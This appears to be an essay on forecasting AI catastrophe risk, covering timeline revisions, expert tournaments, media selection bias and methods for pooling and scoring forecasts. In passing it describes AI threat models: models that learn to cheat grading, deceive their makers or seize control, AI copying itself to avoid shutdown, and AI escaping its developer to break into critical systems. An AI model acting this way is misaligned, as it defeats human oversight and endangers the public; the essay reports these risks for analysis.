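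Some forecasters have responded by moving their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario "AI 2027", forecasts when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one of its forecasters moved the median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August. By its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Nextgov/FCW's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (November 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

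These revisions are predictions, so unlike benchmark scores, they can't confirm that earlier forecasts were too slow. Other experts still expect a much longer wait. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree by 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050.

### Why faster progress doesn't settle the size of the risk

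The chance of a catastrophe from powerful AI is the product of two probabilities:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(powerful AI) × *P*(catastrophe if there is powerful AI)

The scored forecasts are evidence about the first but provide very little evidence about the second, which depends on whether AI will have dangerous goals, whether people can control it and how much harm it could do before anyone stops it.

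Someone can therefore underestimate AI progress and still overestimate the risk. Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 6%. If the best-supported figures are 90% and 1%, the overall risk should be 0.9%. The forecaster's estimate of the risk is then nearly seven times too high, even though their 30% chance of powerful AI arriving is only a third of what it should be.

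If forecasters become more confident that AGI will arrive but don't change their estimate of the chance of extinction if it does, their overall estimate of the risk should rise. After the 2022 tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a further question that assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. Becoming certain of AGI would therefore seem to more than quadruple their estimate.

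Even this increase may be partly due to the wording of the follow-up question, which asked about human extinction from any cause, not just AI. Superforecasters had already put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1%. Either way, they disagree with people like Yampolskiy mostly about what powerful AI would do, so a superforecaster who had predicted every benchmark perfectly could still have thought extinction very unlikely.

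The speed of progress matters more in the expert panel's estimates. The panel's median estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists both explained that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. If the expert in the earlier example raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, that expert's overall estimate should rise from 3.6% to 6.8%.

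The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions, such as those about AI benchmarks, and their estimates of long-term risks, such as extinction. The tournament's record so far therefore gives no good reason to trust the worried forecasters more than the calm ones, or vice versa.

### Can argument close the gap?

If people disagree about AI risk because they have heard different claims, a long discussion should bring them closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and the other 11 were concerned experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

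For eight weeks the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments weren't what changed their estimates. Both sides could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

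Both groups thought powerful AI was likely, so disagreement about whether it is coming doesn't explain the gap in their risk estimates either. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the sceptics' median date for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone would remain difficult. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, such as large mammals after humans reached most continents.

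The two groups also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%.

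The sceptics spent about two working weeks on the subject, and their median estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 percentage points. This is evidence against the simple theory that attention to doom claims makes people believe them. The experiment is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the concerned experts were worried only because nobody had shown them the sceptics' arguments.

But Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who already disagreed strongly and who may be especially hard to persuade. The public has less settled views and could be much easier to influence. Years of reading alarming or dismissive claims might also have shaped the participants' general outlook before the project began, in ways that eight weeks couldn't undo. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have good evidence, but relying on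 peers in this way also keeps a cascade going.

In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Coverage of AI can't easily explain why someone worries more about nuclear war, so some of the difference between people's estimates probably comes from how dangerous they generally think the world is.

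In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-term forecasts would be. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when their forecasts could not soon be proved wrong.

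This is some reason to suspect that the highest estimates are too high. However, someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also make ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones. Overestimating how many people agree with you is a clearer mistake, but it concerns other people's opinions rather than AI. The tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-term forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But this method can't identify someone who is right when nearly everyone else is wrong.

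A commenter on Rosenberg and colleagues' summary argued that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. I think this deserves some weight, especially because superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. It would deserve more if the same kind of forecaster hadn't been so wrong about AI's progress.

### Two positions from November 2026

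The disagreement has continued as AI has improved. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. The worry is that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, so models learn to cheat the grading. A model that cheats this way might deceive its makers or seize control once it becomes stronger.

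Unlike most doom claims, Christiano's warning has a deadline, but the word "high" in it could mean 10% or 60%. It also concerns loss of control rather than extinction. If no loss of control has happened by late 2029, that will be only modest evidence against the warning, favouring a 1% forecast over a 50% forecast by about two to one.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but don't assume this would end in superintelligence. They think how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They want governments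 to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

That gap is a good reason to be careful with the scored forecasts, because most of the AI questions that forecasters got wrong were about tests with checkable answers. Persuading a hostile government and running a secret factory don't have checkable answers, so forecasters could have badly underestimated AI's mathematics scores and still be roughly right about how soon AI will be able to do these things.

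How much slow adoption protects people depends on how a catastrophe would happen. An AI that needed control of hospitals, armies and power stations would have to wait until their managers trusted it with those systems, which could take decades. An AI that escaped from its developer and broke into those systems would not need that trust. Christiano's three-year deadline is much easier to believe for a takeover by break-in than for one that depends on managers handing over control.

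## How should a forecaster correct for uneven attention?

A forecaster can correct for uneven attention by comparing how likely a story was to reach them if the risk were high with how likely it was if the risk were low. The correction can be large, but its size depends on how strongly media coverage favours bad news, which nobody has measured well for AI. A forecaster who assumes this bias is stronger than it is will discount bad news too much and underestimate the risk.

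### Allowing for missing stories

Suppose the world is either low-risk, where 10% of events involving AI are bad, or high-risk, where 20% are. In both cases, a bad event is five times as likely as a good one to reach a particular reader. The reader initially assigns a 10% chance to the world being high-risk, then sees ten stories, four of them bad.

If the reader forgets about the filter, each bad story seems twice as likely in the high-risk world (20% versus 10%), and each good story slightly less likely (80% versus 90%). The ten stories together then favour high risk by

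(0.2/0.1)⁴ × (0.8/0.9)⁶ ≈ 7.9 to 1

and the reader's estimate jumps from 10% to about 47%.

With the filter, bad stories should make up about 36% of what the reader sees in the low-risk world and 56% in the high-risk world. The ratio becomes

(0.556/0.357)⁴ × (0.444/0.643)⁶ ≈ 0.64 to 1

and the estimate falls to about 7%. Four bad stories out of ten is close to what the low-risk world would produce, so the stories are mildly reassuring even though they seem alarming.

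The answer changes a great deal with the strength of the filter:

| How much likelier a bad event is to reach the reader | Evidence for high risk | Estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 7.9 to 1 | 47% |
| 2 times | 3.3 to 1 | 27% |
| 4 times | 1.0 to 1 | 10% |
| 5 times | 0.64 to 1 | 7% |
| 10 times | 0.16 to 1 | 2% |

Someone who thinks the media are heavily biased might assume a factor of ten and conclude that the risk is 2%. If the true factor is two, the right answer is 27%, and ignoring the filter would have given a better estimate. The factor also differs between sources. In the Upworthy trials, an extra negative word raised clicks by only 2.3%, but a social media feed of viral posts could have a much stronger filter.

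*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment very similar to this example. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 balls, with an equal chance that 10, 40 or 60 of them were red. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed the participant every red ball, but each blue ball only 10% of the time. The participant then guessed how many balls in the urn were red.

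The 62 people who knew this rule guessed "60" in 31% of cases, close to the correct third. Another 62, who knew only that some draws would stay hidden, guessed "60" in 53% of cases, and a final 62, who had no warning, did so in 57%. People became more confident as the rounds went on, and the vague warning didn't reduce their confidence.

This is discouraging for newspaper readers, because "bad news sells" is also a vague warning. But the people who knew the exact rule corrected for it well, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. The people who saw Enke's on-screen reminder, which halved the error, also knew the rule. A reader may do better with a specific guess, such as "bad stories are three times as likely to reach me", than with a general suspicion of the media. Since the guess could easily be wrong, it makes sense to repeat the calculation with a factor of one and a factor of ten.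 If the answer changes from 47% to 2%, the stories don't justify much confidence either way.

### Finding the events that nobody reported

A forecaster with a complete count of events doesn't need to guess how attention filters them. Suppose AI agents carry out 10 million tasks and cause 20 serious accidents one year, then carry out 60 million tasks and cause 60 serious accidents the next. Newspapers could correctly report that accidents have tripled, but the accident rate has halved, from two per million tasks to one.

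The accident rate is the better figure for judging whether the agents are becoming more reliable, and the total is better for judging how much harm they do. If a single accident could be catastrophic, 60 million chances for one are worse than 10 million at the same rate. Neither figure shows how likely an accident is to kill everyone. The total can also rise just because companies start disclosing accidents they used to keep private.

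When no complete count exists, the forecaster can look for both good and bad outcomes that went unreported. After reading about an agent that deleted a hospital's records, they could find out how many hospitals use similar agents without trouble. They could also look for unannounced failed trials when a company reports a successful product launch. Slow harms, such as firms quietly hiring fewer junior staff, are worth searching for separately.

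A forecaster can also listen to two opposing advocates, which takes less work. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky notes that courts do this because one lawyer or the other has a motive to present each piece of evidence. He thinks it works almost as well as one curious investigator when there are only two possible answers, but he says real questions often have more. A campaigner who warns of extinction and a company that promises abundance might both leave out the possibility that AI will be fairly ordinary, since neither gains from mentioning it.

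A forecast is also more informative when the forecaster reviews the evidence before choosing a probability. Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* describes someone who wants to know which of two boxes contains a diamond, and who lists all the signs on both boxes before writing down a probability. An advocate hired to sell one box starts with the conclusion that it holds the diamond and picks signs to support that, so the conclusion is weak evidence of where the diamond is.

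A forecaster should also write down an estimate of AI risk before looking at anyone else's. If they write 2%, then read that a famous researcher says 20% and move to 8%, they can ask what justified the change. A new argument might justify it. If they learned only the number, they are trusting the researcher's judgment and should check whether they have already counted that opinion through people who copied it.

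### How many opinions is twenty opinions?

Statisticians have a simple formula for this problem. If *n* people make equally good estimates and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the average of all the estimates is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. Twenty people with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 20/10.5, or about two. Adding more people barely helps, because even a million of them would still count as only two. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty people count as about seven.

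The number of independent warnings can greatly change a forecaster's conclusion. If a forecaster starts with a 1% chance of catastrophe and multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each independent expert warning, twenty warnings would raise the estimate to 97%, but two would raise it only to about 2.2%.

The *r* in the formula measures whether people make the same mistakes, which is different from whether they agree. If twenty engineers measure a bridge separately and all measure well, their results will agree closely, and that agreement is good evidence. Nobody can measure forecasters' errors about human extinction, so a forecaster has to estimate *r* from indirect clues, such as whether people cite the same few essays, had the same teachers or changed their minds after the same viral post.

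The same adjustment applies to opinions that the risk is low. If twenty executives dismiss the risk and all rely on one colleague's judgment, their views also count as about one opinion.

### Averaging estimates that disagree

After allowing for copying, a forecaster may still have several estimates that are far apart. For example, five people might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. There are three common ways to combine these estimates:

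| Method | Result | Result if the lowest estimate were one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% |

To calculate the geometric mean, the forecaster converts each probability to odds (10% becomes 1 to 9), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, while the geometric mean can change a lot when one person changes their estimate from one tiny probability to another.

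Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right way to pool estimates depends on what they represent. The mean is correct when exactly one of several pictures of the world applies. If each of five people's pictures has a one in five chance of being right, the overall risk is the sum of one-fifth of each estimate, or 13.2%.

The geometric mean works better when everyone is judging the same situation from overlapping evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains that it can be read as averaging the strength of the experts' evidence. The median works well when some answers may be careless, because the person who said 50% could have said 99% without changing it. But it also ignores an outlier who knows something the others don't. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the resolved questions in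 the 2022 existential risk tournament, the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for taking the mean of the probabilities. In its example, two experts say 1% and 10%, and you don't know which of them to trust. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. I find this argument fairly convincing for AI extinction, because much of the disagreement is about which picture of powerful AI is right. But a forecaster needn't give each picture equal weight. If the person who says 50% has only a 2% chance of being right and the other four split the remaining 98% equally, the mean falls from 13.2% to 4.9%.

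No method of averaging can fix a biased choice of people. The mean estimate is 30% if journalists quote only the two most worried of the five, and 0.55% if a company invites only the two calmest to its conference. It is better to decide whose estimates to include before seeing the numbers, or to use everyone who answered a survey.

### When an average is too timid

The right combined forecast is sometimes more extreme than any of the individual ones. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which two experts forecast whether a coin will land heads. The coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Each expert has seen one flip land heads, so each forecasts 2/3. Averaging their forecasts also gives 2/3, which is correct if they saw the same flip. But if they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right answer by Laplace's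 formula is 3/4.

*Extremizing* means moving a combined forecast further from 50% to account for separate evidence like this. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, in its model, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt. According to Tammet and colleagues, extremizing has also improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that the best adjustment gets smaller as forecasters have more information in common, and that moving the forecast toward 50% is sometimes better.

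For rare events, pushing an estimate away from 50% can make it much worse. Suppose two forecasters both start with a 1% chance of catastrophe, study separate evidence and reach 5%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by about 5.2. If the two sets of evidence are independent both when the catastrophe is coming and when it isn't, the combined estimate should multiply the original odds by 5.2 twice, which gives about 22%. But because 5% is below 50%, the usual method would push the estimate below 5%. Multiplying the forecasters' odds together gives 0.3%. The correct formula, which Tammet and colleagues also give, starts from the 1% that the forecasters shared before they saw any evidence.

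Forecasters of AI extinction have no agreed starting point, and most have read the same arguments, so there is little reason to extremize their average by moving it closer to 0% or 100%.

### Choosing indicators before the news arrives

A forecaster who decides in advance which events would change their mind depends less on what journalists choose to cover. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*, looking for early signs of extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the outcome.

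One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will take an action, such as freezing assets, that affects at least 1% of the population for over a year. Another is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI that has shown power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking or taking control of financial accounts.

Eight forecasters, almost all of them superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move their estimate of the chance of extinction. A good indicator needs both a reasonable chance of happening and a large effect on the estimate. An event that would raise someone's estimate from 1% to 50% is of little use if its chance of happening is one in a million. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on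 two forecasting websites. This result is preliminary because there were only eight forecasters, and people may not react to the events as they expect to. The method also took a lot of work. Metaculus has since opened four of the indicators to the public, along with questions about how likely extinction would be if each event happened or didn't.

Conditional estimates also reveal a common mistake, which is to raise an estimate when a warning sign appears but not lower it when the sign doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 5% chance and a particular warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If the sign would raise their estimate to 17%, its absence should lower the estimate to 2%, because 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%. A forecaster who would move to 17% with the sign but stay at 5% without it should already have an estimate of 7.4%.

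Setting a date to check each indicator is a useful defence against uneven attention. An AI that escapes its developer's control will make headlines, but a month without an escape will not. A forecaster who reacts only to headlines will therefore raise their estimate after each incident and never lower it after a quiet month. Checking on set dates makes the quiet months count too, though the forecaster should lower the estimate only a little if the indicator was unlikely to appear that soon.

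### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters usually learn from being wrong, but *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes around 100 separate questions to distinguish skill from luck. AI extinction can't provide even one useful result, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

One substitute for measuring accuracy is checking logical consistency, which researchers can do immediately. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI forecaster that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. A trader could bet against both forecasts and make a profit whoever won. Paleka and colleagues used the size of this guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency in forecasts by several language models. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate.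 For some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9.

A forecaster can apply that check to AI risk by multiplying their probability that powerful AI arrives by their probability that it then causes a catastrophe, and comparing the result with their direct estimate of both happening.

Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted forecasts to remove contradictions, and its accuracy didn't improve. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by training a language model to read the reasons behind conflicting forecasts before revising them. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed more than 80% of the inconsistency. Without the reasons, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. If people are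 similar, someone with contradictory estimates should go back to their reasons instead of averaging the estimates. But consistency can't show who is right about extinction, since a person who gives every catastrophe a zero chance will pass all the checks.

Another substitute is *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021) tested it on 1,284 people, using ten questions about matters such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases later that month. They split participants at random into three groups and told each group that its prizes would depend on accuracy, on closeness to a panel of superforecasters' answers, or on luck. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both did better than the luck group. On a second measure, which covered the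 whole range of each forecast, rewarding accuracy directly worked slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder, but weaker evidence about extinction, because superforecasters have a proven record on short-term questions and none on extinction. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if forecasters expect one another to be biased. Suppose everyone privately believes the risk is 2% but expects the others to say 6% after a month of frightening headlines. They will all say 6% and get excellent scores. Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people with strong records, so that nobody has reason to expect bias. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a separate paper by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends using the method alongside ordinary accuracy scores, which seems wise.

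*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which people forecast one after another until it closes at a random moment. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns money according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one. The final forecast stands in for the truth because the person who made it has seen all the earlier ones.

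Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then a stable strategy, but only if people start from the same beliefs and their evidence is independent given the truth. Neither condition holds for AI extinction. They also note that limited tests of related methods have had mixed results.

*Save 2050* (2026) proposes scoring distant forecasts in stages, as futures traders settle their gains and losses every day instead of waiting for delivery. A forecast about 2100 might receive a score in 2030 based on early indicators and on what forecasters believe by then. I would trust the indicators more, because if alarming or reassuring stories have distorted opinion in 2030, a score based on opinion will reward people for predicting the distortion.

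### Should forecasters discount only the alarming claims?

The main objection to correcting for uneven attention is that the way a claim spreads doesn't show whether it is true. A warning can go viral because it is frightening, whether or not it is correct. Someone who dismisses a warning because frightening claims spread easily has explained why they heard it without showing that it is wrong.

The filtered-evidence calculation supports this objection. Suppose a warning of extinction would reach a reader 95% of the time if the risk were high and 90% of the time if it were low. Hearing the warning should raise a 10% estimate to only about 10.5%. So the warning's arrival is almost no evidence of high risk, but it is no reason to *lower* the estimate. The reader still has to judge how good the argument is. In the earlier example, the estimate fell below 10% only because the reader saw fewer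 bad stories than they would expect if the risk were high.

Discounting only alarming stories also creates a bias, because companies publicise good news about AI. Suppose people's readiness to share bad news makes bad events five times as likely as good ones to reach the reader, but publicity then makes good events 2.5 times as likely to get through. Bad events are then only twice as likely as good ones to reach the reader. A reader who corrects for both effects should put the chance of high risk at 27%, while one who corrects only for the sharing of bad news will put it at 7%.

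Forecasters should scrutinise alarming and reassuring claims equally, but they don't have to discount them equally. If they have good evidence that a website favours bad news threefold and does nothing comparable for good news, they should correct for exactly that. They shouldn't assume such a filter exists because they dislike the conclusion. To test for this, they can imagine the same source reporting that AI is safe, with the same evidence and the same number of views. If they would have believed that report, they need a better reason to reject the alarming one.

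### Keeping the estimate separate from the decision

A small probability can justify precautions when the loss would be large, but the size of the loss is no reason to report a higher probability. Suppose an adviser thinks a disaster has a 1% chance but tells a minister 5% to be on the safe side. The minister, who also wants to be safe, treats it as 10%. Neither has learned anything new about the disaster, and the minister may now take money away from preventing a more likely one.

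Keeping the two apart also shows when a disagreement about probability matters. Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion and would fully prevent an economic loss of $100 billion. It is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 2%. If the five estimates from earlier were about this loss, the mean (13.2%), the median (5%) and the geometric mean (3.5%) would all be above that threshold, so the minister wouldn't need to choose between them. If the measure cost $8 billion, the threshold would be 8% and only the mean would be above it. The decision would then depend on the choice of method, so it would be worth investigating whether the five people have different pictures of the world or different readings of the same evidence.
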